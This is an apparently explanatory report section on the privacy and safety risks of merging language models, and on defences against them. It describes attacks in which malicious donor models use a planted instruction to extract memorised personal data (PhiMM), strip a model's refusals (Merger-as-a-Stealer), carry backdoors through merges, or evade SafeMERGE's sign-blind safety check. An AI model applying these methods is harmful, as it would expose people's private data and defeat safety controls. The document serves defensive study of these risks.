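Changing a model's weights can make memorised text easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues kept training models on new text and found 177 cases in which an email address became extractable only after the model had seen other people's similar addresses. When they repeated the training without text that contained matching names, all but 10 of the addresses were no longer extractable. These experiments involved further training, not merging, but merging in a donor trained on similar names could conceivably have the same effect.

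### Merging as a way to remove data

Some researchers use merging for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to make a language model forget selected documents, including made-up biographies with phone numbers and home addresses. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the entry that came second out of 26, which used TIES to merge two specialised models into one that forgot neither too much nor too little. The team warned that membership tests and measures of overlapping text are not enough to prove that a model has forgotten data.

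A stronger approach is to plan for deletion from the start. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate model for each source of data, such as one person's posts, and add the task vectors together. If someone asks for deletion, the developer subtracts that person's task vector, which leaves exactly the model that would have existed without their data. Storing thousands of task vectors would take a lot of space, so the developer waits for a request and then retrains on that person's data to recreate the vector. The retraining must reproduce the vector exactly, which requires the original data and the same random choices, software and hardware.

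Subtracting a donor's contribution doesn't undo its effect on a TIES merge, because each donor affects how much of the others' changes survive. In the two-weight example, donor B's change of +0.6 to the second weight overrode A's change of −0.1, and the merge gave 2.3. Subtracting B's contribution leaves 2.0, but a TIES merge without B would have given 1.95. Kuo and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a random sign for every weight before training. Each model may change a weight only in the chosen direction, so the models' changes never have opposite signs and no model's training depends on another's. They merged up to 2,500 models this way, and removing data took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

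This method suits an organisation that controls all the training. Someone who merges donors from the Hub can remove a whole donor by repeating the merge without it, but can't remove one person's record from a donor.

### A donor that responds to a planted instruction

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called PhiMM, which, unlike these experiments, uses a donor built to leak data. The attacker trains the donor to follow a special instruction, either to fill in personal details missing from a text or to state whether a text was in the training data. The attacker also gives the donor a useful skill, such as mathematics, and uploads it. If someone merges it with a private model and puts the result online, the attacker can send the instruction to the service.

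The memorised text comes from the private donor. The malicious donor, which doesn't contain the victim's data, makes the merged model follow the instruction.

The researchers tested four models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. They used three datasets for extraction and three for membership inference, and gave each donor equal weight in the merge. The table shows how often each attack recovered a personal detail. A prefix attack gives the model the words that came before the detail. An ordinary extraction prompt asks the model to fill in the missing detail without using the planted instruction.

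| Attack | Llama-3.2-3B, Enron emails: before merge | After merge | Average of all models and datasets: before merge | After merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix attack | 17.4% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary extraction prompt | 3.5% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Planted instruction | 3.3% | 27.4% | 2.3% | 15.0% |

The prefix attack became less successful in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the planted instruction became more successful in all 12. The first result fits the finding that merging weakens memorisation of text, though the malicious donor's special training may also have contributed.

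A harmless specialist donor did not have this effect. The planted instruction worked 2.3% of the time before merging and 2.0% after merging with a real specialist, but 14.8% after merging with a malicious donor disguised as one. On Llama, the merge with the disguised donor answered medical questions almost as well as the merge with a real medical model, scoring 48.3% compared with 49.0%. However, the researchers tested merges with harmless donors only against the planted instruction, so these results don't show how harmless donors affect other attacks.

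### What the reported averages mean

Guo, Shi and colleagues report that the leakage of personal details rose by 3.9% on average, which seems small beside a rise from 3.3% to 27.4%. They don't explain how they calculated it, and none of the obvious averages gives exactly 3.9:

- The planted instruction alone gained 12.7 percentage points.
- All three attacks together gained 3.2 points, because the prefix attack's losses offset much of the planted instruction's gain.
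- The strongest attack available in each case gained 4.9 points, from 10.1% before merging to 15.0% afterwards.

The reported figure probably averages attacks that improved with attacks that got worse. The third comparison is the most useful for judging the danger, because an attacker can choose the best method. By that measure, merging with the malicious donor increased leakage by about half. For Llama and the Enron emails, leakage under the best attack rose from 17.4% to 27.4%.

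The reported 17.4% rise in membership leakage can be explained by the planted instruction's AUC, which rose from 50.2% to 67.4%, or by 17.3 points before rounding. Scores on the two standard tests changed little, from 76.0% to 76.2% for the test with a reference model and from 74.0% to 71.7% for the test with altered texts. Both tests still outperformed the planted instruction, but they require word probabilities. Merging therefore did not help an attacker who already had those probabilities, but it let an attacker who saw only text replies do better than guessing.

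*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) helps explain why extraction can become easier while standard membership test results stay the same. Those tests check how well the model predicts a record's words in their original order, but not whether some other prompt would make the model output the record. Che and colleagues built a model that output a hidden text word for word in response to one prompt, although standard audits found nothing wrong. They had to control both the training and the way the model ran, so ordinary merging is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a company still can't conclude from an unchanged membership score that a merge is safe.

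### A donor that removes the refusal to share personal details

A private chat model may have memorised an email address but refuse to give it out. Merging can remove that refusal, just as it can remove refusals of harmful requests. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, designed a donor model to do this. In their scenario, several parties, one of them malicious, give their models to a trusted organisation, which merges the models and lets every party query the result.

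The researchers first fine-tuned a victim model on 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then trained it to withhold personal details. The malicious donor had learned only to agree to answer questions about people's details. Its training data included the names of the 200 people but none of their addresses.

Before merging, LLaMA-2-13B output none of the addresses. After a SLERP merge with the malicious donor weighted at 0.2, it output 76% of them exactly. With task arithmetic, the rate was 75.5%. When the researchers used a different method to train the victim model to withhold details, the rates were 70% with SLERP and 69% with task arithmetic.

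The victim model had already memorised the addresses before the merge, so the rise from 0% to 76% measures how completely the merge removed its refusal to reveal them. A jailbreak might have extracted some of them without a merge. PhiMM's results look smaller partly because the prefix attack had already recovered many details before merging.

There is also reason to be cautious about the 76% figure. Five victim models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, all reached 75.5% or 76% on the Enron addresses with the first kind of training. Such close agreement suggests that something in the data or the scoring limited the scores. Real email addresses often contain the owner's name, so a model may also guess parts of them.

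Invented random details are a better test of memory, so Lu and colleagues made a second dataset of them, including phone numbers and bitcoin addresses. They also tested an attacker who didn't know the victims' names and trained the donor on other invented people instead. The table shows how often the merged LLaMA-2-13B gave the exact answer.

| Detail | Attacker knew the names | Attacker didn't know the names |
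|---|---|---|
| Home address | 73.5% | 70.5% |
| Bitcoin address | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Phone number | 61.5% | 52.5% |
| Social security number | 38.5% | 29.5% |
| Email address | 17.0% | 36.0% |

Nobody could guess a bitcoin address from a name, so the merged model must have been reproducing memorised data. The attack does not require the victims' details, and the attacker can train the donor without their names, but must name a person when querying the merged model.

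The researchers also built malicious donors from three specialist models, which kept varying amounts of their skill after merging. The merge with the code model scored 20.1% on a programming test, compared with 23.8% for the original specialist. The merge with WizardLM, an instruction-following model, scored 5.1% on a test of that skill, compared with 12.7% for WizardLM alone. The WizardLM merge also leaked the most, revealing 63% of the email addresses when the models were merged using SLERP. A careful tester might reject that merge for its poor performance without suspecting a privacy problem.

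### Why a middling merge weight leaks the most

The leak depends on both donors, because the malicious donor leads the merged model to answer and the private donor supplies the memorised details. The two merge weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

Suppose that, when the malicious donor has a merge weight of 0.1, the merged model answers 30% of questions about personal details and retains 90% of the details. It then leaks 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of them. At a weight of 0.25, it might answer 80% of the questions and retain 70% of the details, and so leak 56%. At 0.4, it might answer 95% but retain only 20%, and so leak 19%. Its other answers at that weight would contain invented details.

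Lu and colleagues found this pattern for some kinds of detail when they merged a malicious donor with a Qwen model of 14 billion weights:

| Merge weight of the malicious donor | Home address | Email address | Phone number | Social security number | Bitcoin address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| 0.25 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 17.0% | 36.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.30 | 55.0% | 36.0% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 2.0% |

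Home and email addresses leaked most at 0.25. Bitcoin addresses leaked most at 0.20 and had almost disappeared by 0.30. They are long random strings, and one wrong character makes the answer wrong, so even slight dilution greatly reduces correct recall.

The researchers report that the merged model goes back to refusing when the malicious donor's weight is below about 0.05, and invents details when it is above about 0.4. These limits depend on the models. The merge with the malicious version of WizardLM gave out 63% of the addresses at a weight of 0.4. Someone merging models therefore can't rely on a particular weight to prevent leaks.

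### How far the results apply to real merges

Both attacks depend on what the private model has memorised, and the experiments favoured the attacker in this respect. Lu and colleagues deliberately made their victim models memorise 200 people's details. They cite an earlier finding that most extraction methods recover fewer than 10% of email addresses with a single query. A company that fine-tunes for one pass on varied emails may have a model that has memorised far less, which would leave less for a merge to expose.

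PhiMM also assumes that the attacker has data much like the victim's. For extraction, the researchers gave half of each dataset to the attacker and the other half to the victim. A real attacker might have old emails from the same company, but would more often have to use less similar data. The attacker also needs the text around the missing detail.

Some of PhiMM's successes may be correct guesses rather than leaks. Places were the easiest details to recover from the Enron emails and from a collection of court cases, and gender was the easiest in the third dataset. A donor model trained on half the court cases could learn which countries they often mention and guess correctly without using data memorised by the victim model. The main comparisons don't measure how often the malicious donor would be right on its own.

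The main experiments in Merger-as-a-Stealer don't test a merge between the victim and only a harmless donor. Ordinary merging can weaken refusals, so a harmless donor with little safety training might also expose some memorised details. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the 76% required a malicious donor. If a harmless donor can have a similar effect, companies that merge private chat models face a risk even when nobody attacks the merge.

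The two papers tested models with about 2 to 14 billion weights. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that leakage rose with size within the small range they tested, which gives no reason to expect larger models to leak less. Later attacks on merging have other aims. RogueMerge, for example, extracts a chat service's hidden instructions, not its training data.

Chat services can also leak more than training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of users' conversations. They argue that other dangers have received too little attention, such as AI agents passing on private documents, or models working out where someone lives from harmless-looking clues. For the company in the example, a merge that leaks old emails may be a less urgent risk than an assistant with access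 to everyone's current inbox.

### Protecting the data before the merge

The developer of a private donor can limit leaks during fine-tuning. The best-understood method is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. In each training step, the developer caps the influence of every example and then adds random noise. The method guarantees that, for any outcome,

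probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The guarantee survives merging because it covers anything someone later does with the donor's weights without using the private data again. This includes averaging the donor with others, merging it using TIES, or merging it with a donor built to leak data. The guarantee holds even if the person merging doesn't detect the malicious donor.

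Training the donors privately makes the merge less accurate, however. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the drop in accuracy is larger than the damage to each donor explains. With ε = 4, private donors for eight image tasks averaged 79.7% accuracy on their own, but a TIES merge of them averaged only 57.5%. As with the earlier bound on averaging two models, the penalty for merging grows with how sharply the loss curves and how far the merge moves the weights. The researchers found that noisy training worsens both by leaving the donors further from the base model and in regions where the loss curves more sharply.

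Their method, DP-Merging, changes the fine-tuning in two ways. At each step, it moves the weights a little in the direction that increases the loss, then calculates the update from there. This favours weights where small changes raise the loss only a little. It also pulls the weights gently back towards the base model. The table shows the accuracy of TIES merges of image models (ViT-B/32) and the average scores of merges of a small language model (RoBERTa-Large).

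| ε | Image tasks, standard private training | Image tasks, DP-Merging | Language tasks, standard private training | Language tasks, DP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 52.8% | 58.6% | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 57.5% | 62.1% | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 62.0% | 66.7% | 76.3 | 77.8 |

DP-Merging improved accuracy at every level of privacy, but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. At ε = 4, the image merge was still 17.6 points less accurate than the separate private donors. Liu and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy and did not include extraction attacks, so the case for privacy rests on the mathematical guarantee.

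Differential privacy's guarantee is weak for details that are easy to guess. Ignoring δ, an attacker's chance of naming a secret correctly is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it if the example were not in the training data. At ε = 4, this factor is about 55, so a random four-digit code, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being guessed, would leak at most 0.55% of the time. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the limit rises to 30%. For someone's gender, the limit is above 100% in both cases, so it gives no protection. Che and colleagues prove that differential privacy can reliably prevent extraction only when a secret is hard enough to guess in advance.

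The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time, so a customer whose address appears in twenty emails has weaker protection than one whose address appears once. Liu and colleagues also assume that no example appears in more than one donor's data. In Zaman and colleagues' experiments, the text that survived averaging was shared text, so removing duplicates within and between datasets would help in both cases.

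A developer can instead change the training data. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting names, phone numbers and addresses from the medical records did little to stop the invented medicine names from leaking, because the filter didn't classify them as personal. It worked better to have another language model rewrite each record and replace rare details with plausible fictional ones. Fine-tuning on the rewritten records protected privacy better than ordinary fine-tuning and usually preserved more of the model's ability than differential privacy, but it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The experiments didn't include merging, but a donor that wasn't trained on the real details can't pass them on to a merged model.

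## Checks and merging methods that reduce the risks

The developer of a donor model, the person merging and the repository's operators can each catch different problems before a merged model is used. The developer controls the donor's training data, the person merging chooses the donors and how to combine them, and the operators can inspect every upload. Merging can also restore refusals that a model has lost, by combining it with a model that still has them.

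### Before a donor is published

Only the donor's developer can protect personal details before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues planted medical records with invented medicine names, then tested for leaks in two ways. They gave the fine-tuned model a patient's record up to the point where the medicine appeared, and separately asked it which medicine that patient took.

Differentially private fine-tuning (with ε = 8) protected even medicines that appeared 64 times, which deleting names and addresses did not. Having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite the records to replace rare details also protected them.

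Rewrites by GPT-5.5 protected privacy better than those by Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers, but training on Qwen's rewrites produced more capable models. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company might have to accept the weaker protection.

Unlike differential privacy, rewriting gives no guarantee that carries over to a merge. A company that relies on it could add invented records to its data before fine-tuning, then prompt the merged model for them. If the model outputs the invented details, it will probably output real ones too. This check would miss a leak that needs an attacker's secret instruction, as in PhiMM.

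### What a repository shows about a donor

A downloaded donor can be dangerous even before anyone merges it. Some weight files use Python's "pickle" format, which can run a program when someone opens the file, and some models come with code that the user must run to load them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared how five repositories handle these risks.

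Hugging Face had the most thorough checks of the five platforms. It scans every upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords or keys, runs scanners from two security companies, and marks each file as safe or infected. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub had no documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions by hand. None of the five fully isolates a model's own code from the user's computer.

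Someone merging models can avoid much of this risk by choosing donor models in the Safetensors format, which stores weights without executable code, and by not running code from their repositories. Only about 2% to 4% of models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG need such code.

The scans that Siddiq and colleagues describe look for known patterns in files. None involves asking the model harmful questions, so a donor with a backdoor in its weights could pass them all. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms which organisation owns an account, but doesn't mean anyone has audited its models. The parent field is optional and unverified, so it isn't a reliable safety check either.

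A model card is supposed to describe the model's risks, but few do. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. About 15.9% had an evaluation and 2.2% had a section on risks and limitations, not counting template text such as "More information needed".

In a smaller group of models whose training data was public and whose size was known, 7.86% of the model cards documented risks. (The abstract gives the number of models in this group as 7,902, but the analysis and tables use 7,092.) The odds of a card having a risk section were about 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation, after allowing for factors such as model size and the number of developers.

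Among 789 of these models that had entered a public leaderboard, however, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of having a risk section. Someone who picks donors from the top of a leaderboard may therefore get less information about their dangers. The study didn't check whether the risk sections were accurate, so even a completed card doesn't replace a test.

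### Using safety data to choose the merge weights

Once the donors are chosen, the person merging has to set their merge weights. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, whose work on misaligned donors came up earlier, proposed treating safety as one of the skills that the merge should preserve:

1. Generate harmful questions with suitable refusals, as well as questions and answers about each donor's speciality.
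2. Give both kinds of data to a merging method that searches for good merge weights.
3. Keep the weights that work best on the combined data.

Suppose one merge solves 50% of mathematics problems and refuses 30% of harmful requests, while another solves 45% and refuses 76%. A search that scores merges only on mathematics will select the first, but one that gives both percentages equal weight will select the second.

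This approach needs no human-written safety dataset, but the search can only choose among the merges that the donor models make possible. If every merge that is good at mathematics is weak at refusing harmful requests, better data won't help. The search would also miss a backdoor unless the generated questions happened to contain the trigger.

### Merging a fine-tuned model back with its aligned original

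A developer who fine-tunes a chat model can weaken its refusals even with harmless data. The simplest repair is to average the result with the original chat model:

θ_repaired = αθ_fine-tuned + (1 − α)θ_chat

Merging a fine-tuned model with the chat model it started from shrinks all the changes from its latest fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that merging towards the base model can weaken safety, so the merge has to use the chat model.

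SafeMERGE applies the repair only to layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, designed it for adapters:

1. Fine-tune one adapter for the task and another on 100 to 2,500 safety examples. The safety adapter can be reused for other tasks.
2. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V, represents safety training.
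3. Compare the task adapter's change, ΔW, with the part of it that lies along V. The score is ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, blend that layer of the task adapter with the same layer of the safety adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

Suppose a layer has two weights and safety training moved only the first, so V = (1, 0). A task change of (3, 4) has the part (3, 0) along V, so its score is 3/5 = 0.6, and SafeMERGE would repair the layer if the threshold were 0.7. A change of (4, 3) scores 0.8 and would be left as it is. Doubling either change would not affect its score, because the test measures direction rather than size.

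The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on grade-school mathematics. Each table cell gives the share of problems solved, then the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. A separate safety model judged the answers.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole model merged with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 25.9%, 9.5% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
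| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.1%, 13.5% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 69.3%, 17.4% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 65.7%, 17.7% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

Merging the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model always made it safer, but for Qwen-2.5 this lost half of the gain from fine-tuning. SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the gain, and three of its four models gave fewer harmful answers than the original. This is possible because the safety adapter adds new training.

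Subtracting a harmful model's task vector was sometimes safer than SafeMERGE. On a medical task with Llama-2, it left 5.8% harmful answers, compared with 8.1% for SafeMERGE. But it cut accuracy from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the original model's 55.2%, while SafeMERGE kept 72.2%. A developer who can still change the training data can use the simpler method of adding safety examples to it. Doing this with the mathematics data for Llama-3.1 gave 77.4% accuracy and 12.5% harmful answers, fairly close to SafeMERGE's result.

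The repair needs no further training and can run on an ordinary processor. But the researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same safety test whose results they report, so performance on new requests may be somewhat worse. They found that TIES was unreliable for blending the layers and a plain weighted average worked best.

The formula for SafeMERGE's score ignores sign, although Djuhera and colleagues say that the score flags changes that oppose the safety direction. In the example, (4, 3) and (−4, −3) both score 0.8, even though one strengthens safety training and the other reverses it. An attacker could therefore make a donor model by subtracting safety training, and it could pass the test. The experiments covered only accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, not deliberate attacks.

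Related work supports the idea that merging can restore safety. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, found that blending a specialist model's changes with those from safety training made the model safer and preserved its usefulness. *Mix Data or Merge Models? Optimizing for Performance and Safety in Multilingual Contexts* (not the similarly titled study by Yang, Jin and colleagues) reports safety gains of up to 10% across six languages from merging models trained on different safety data, although not every merging method gave consistent gains.

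### Keeping safety changes apart from other skills

The methods above mostly repair one fine-tuned model. LED-Merging is for combining a chat model with one or more specialists. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, argue that TIES and similar methods keep the largest changes, which may not be the ones responsible for refusal. Their method has three steps:

1. **Locate.** Run sample questions for each skill, including safety, through the relevant donor and the base model. Multiply each weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight. The size of the result estimates how much the weight matters to that skill.
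2. **Elect.** Keep a donor's change only if the weight ranks as important in both the donor and the base model.
3. **Disjoint.** If more than one donor has elected the same weight, discard all their changes to it.

The merge then adds the remaining changes to the base model. Where two donors' changes to the same weight conflict, TIES would choose one sign, but LED-Merging keeps the base model's value.

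The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Model | Attack success rate | Mathematics problems solved | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5% | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics model | 42.0% | 79.0% | |
| Code model | 61.3% | | 33.6% |
| Chat + mathematics, task arithmetic | 26.5% | 54.6% | |
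| Chat + mathematics, LED-Merging | 21.0% | 49.9% | |
| Chat + code, task arithmetic | 38.0% | | 37.8% |
| Chat + code, Model Stock | 17.3% | | 47.0% |
| Chat + code, LED-Merging | 14.8% | | 47.2% |

LED-Merging worked well for code. The merged model was safer than either donor and solved more coding problems than the code model, although Model Stock, an older merging method, did almost as well. (The chat model's score of 1% is suspiciously low and may reflect the format of its answers.)

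The merge was hardly worth making for mathematics, because it solved 49.9% of the problems, while the chat model alone solved 81.1% and was about as safe on HarmBench. According to the paper's abstract, LED-Merging preserves 95% of performance, with a mathematics score of 52.4% given as an example. That score comes from a merge of all three donors and is only 66% of the mathematics model's own score.

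A merge of two Mistral-7B models, one for chat and one for mathematics, shows a similar trade-off between safety and skill. LED-Merging cut the attack success rate from 54.8% for the chat model alone to 16%. But the merged model solved only 50.3% of the mathematics problems, about the same as the chat model and far below the mathematics model's 75.4%. Task arithmetic produced a model that solved 60.9% of the problems but had an attack success rate of 55.8%. Some of the improvement in safety may come from lost ability, since a less capable model gives less useful answers to harmful requests.

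Ma and colleagues did not test a donor built to do harm. Such a donor could behave normally on the sample questions, and the first step might then miss the changes that matter.

### Removing backdoors during a merge

Defence-Aware Merging, or DAM, does target malicious donors. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, assume that the person merging doesn't know which donors have backdoors or what the triggers are. DAM therefore calculates a substitute for the trigger:

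1. For each task, find a small alteration to the images that makes the merged model go wrong. In a backdoored model, this alteration tends to have much the same effect as the real trigger.
2. Mark the donors' changes that respond most strongly to the alteration. A second set of marks identifies changes that make the tasks interfere with each other.
3. Adjust both sets of marks in turn, to balance accuracy against resistance to the alteration.
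4. Reset the marked weights to the base model's values and merge what remains.

The process needs sample images but no labels. The researchers tested it by merging six image-recognition models, two of which had backdoors. The table gives accuracy over all six tasks and the attack success rate on the two backdoored ones.

| Merging method | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 72.3% | 92.8% |
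| Fisher merging | 76.3% | 59.6% |
| Concrete AM (the most accurate) | 85.9% | 70.8% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 64.5% |
| Six clean models, not merged | 91.2% | 33.2% |

The last row shows that the trigger patch misled even clean models about a third of the time, so no defence could be expected to bring the attack success rate near zero. DAM removed only a small part of the remaining danger. On satellite images, the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time with DAM, compared with 95.7% with Concrete AM. Fisher merging had a lower attack success rate than DAM but lost much more accuracy. DAM did better when four of the six donors had backdoors, lowering the rate on their tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%.

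Adding clean donors helped more than DAM's own selection of weights. In another test, the researchers added a clean model for each backdoored task, which lowered the average attack success rate with DAM from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for the separate clean models. Even plain averaging with the extra clean models gave 29.5%. Someone who finds two suitable donors for a task, from unrelated developers, could therefore include both. This may not stop attacks designed for merging, because Pawlak and colleagues made a backdoor survive a merge with nine clean models for the same task.

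Yang and colleagues also tested DAM against BadMerging, which raised the average attack success rate by about one point or less. But they report only one average for the whole merge, which could hide a high success rate on one task. They used only image models, so DAM's value against a backdoored language model is unknown. Slightly altering every pixel can't imitate a word trigger, and a language model has no fixed list of labels to check.

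### Testing the merged model

Donor models that pass safety tests can still combine into an unsafe model, as Li and colleagues showed with TrojanMerge. Someone therefore also has to test the merged model, and the person who merges the donors is the first who can.

A test with few requests can miss a low rate of harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to n randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). That limit is 6% for 50 requests, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks or backdoor triggers unless the test includes them.

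The test should also include harmless requests, to check whether the merged model refuses too much, and questions that need each donor model's skills. A merged medical model needs further tests because it has to stay accurate and signal when it is unsure. Song and Zheng describe preserving these qualities through a merge as an open problem.

### What repositories could require, and who would pay

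Hugging Face could require everyone who uploads a merge to include its MergeKit file, which would take almost no effort. It could then repeat the merge and check that the resulting weights match the uploaded ones.

The checking would also take fairly little computing time. If every merge took as long as the slowest in Cong and colleagues' timings, repeating the 222 that people upload in an average week would take about 47 hours on an ordinary server processor. Larger models would take longer. To repeat a DARE merge, the repository would need a record of the random choices, and it couldn't repeat a merge that used a private donor model.

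A dishonest uploader could still present a merge as an original model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that software can't yet reliably detect this. Methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights mostly assume a single parent, and tracing every model on Hugging Face would require comparing millions of pairs of models. A developer can use a fingerprint to search for one particular model in a merge, but this doesn't identify all the donor models.

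Gated access works earlier, by limiting who can download a donor. Casper and colleagues recommend gradual release so that developers can look for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Nobody can reliably recall copies once they are public. With gating, the developer has to review requests and honest users have to wait. Making a donor unmergeable avoids that work, but it also blocks permitted merges and may not stop a determined attacker.

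The companies that publish base models report little use of such measures. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned staged release or ways to trace later copies. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of deliberate tampering. The others may have taken precautions without reporting them.

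Safety tests would take a repository much more computing than lineage checks. If it put the 520 harmful requests from the TrojanMerge study to 222 merges a week, it would get about 115,000 answers, which another model would have to judge. Merges make up under 1% of the models on the Hub. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because their designs vary so much.

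Making uploaders pay for testing would discourage many of the people who now share models. Individuals contributed 87.6% of the usable models in Chakraborti and colleagues' data, and risk documentation was more common among larger teams. A repository could instead run a short refusal test on the most downloaded merges and display the results. It would need to keep the questions secret and change them regularly, or uploaders could train their models to pass.

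When a merged model is used in a public service, the company running the service is best placed to pay for thorough testing, because it earns money from the model and knows who its users are. It can also test the model together with its own instructions and filters, which model repositories don't have access to.
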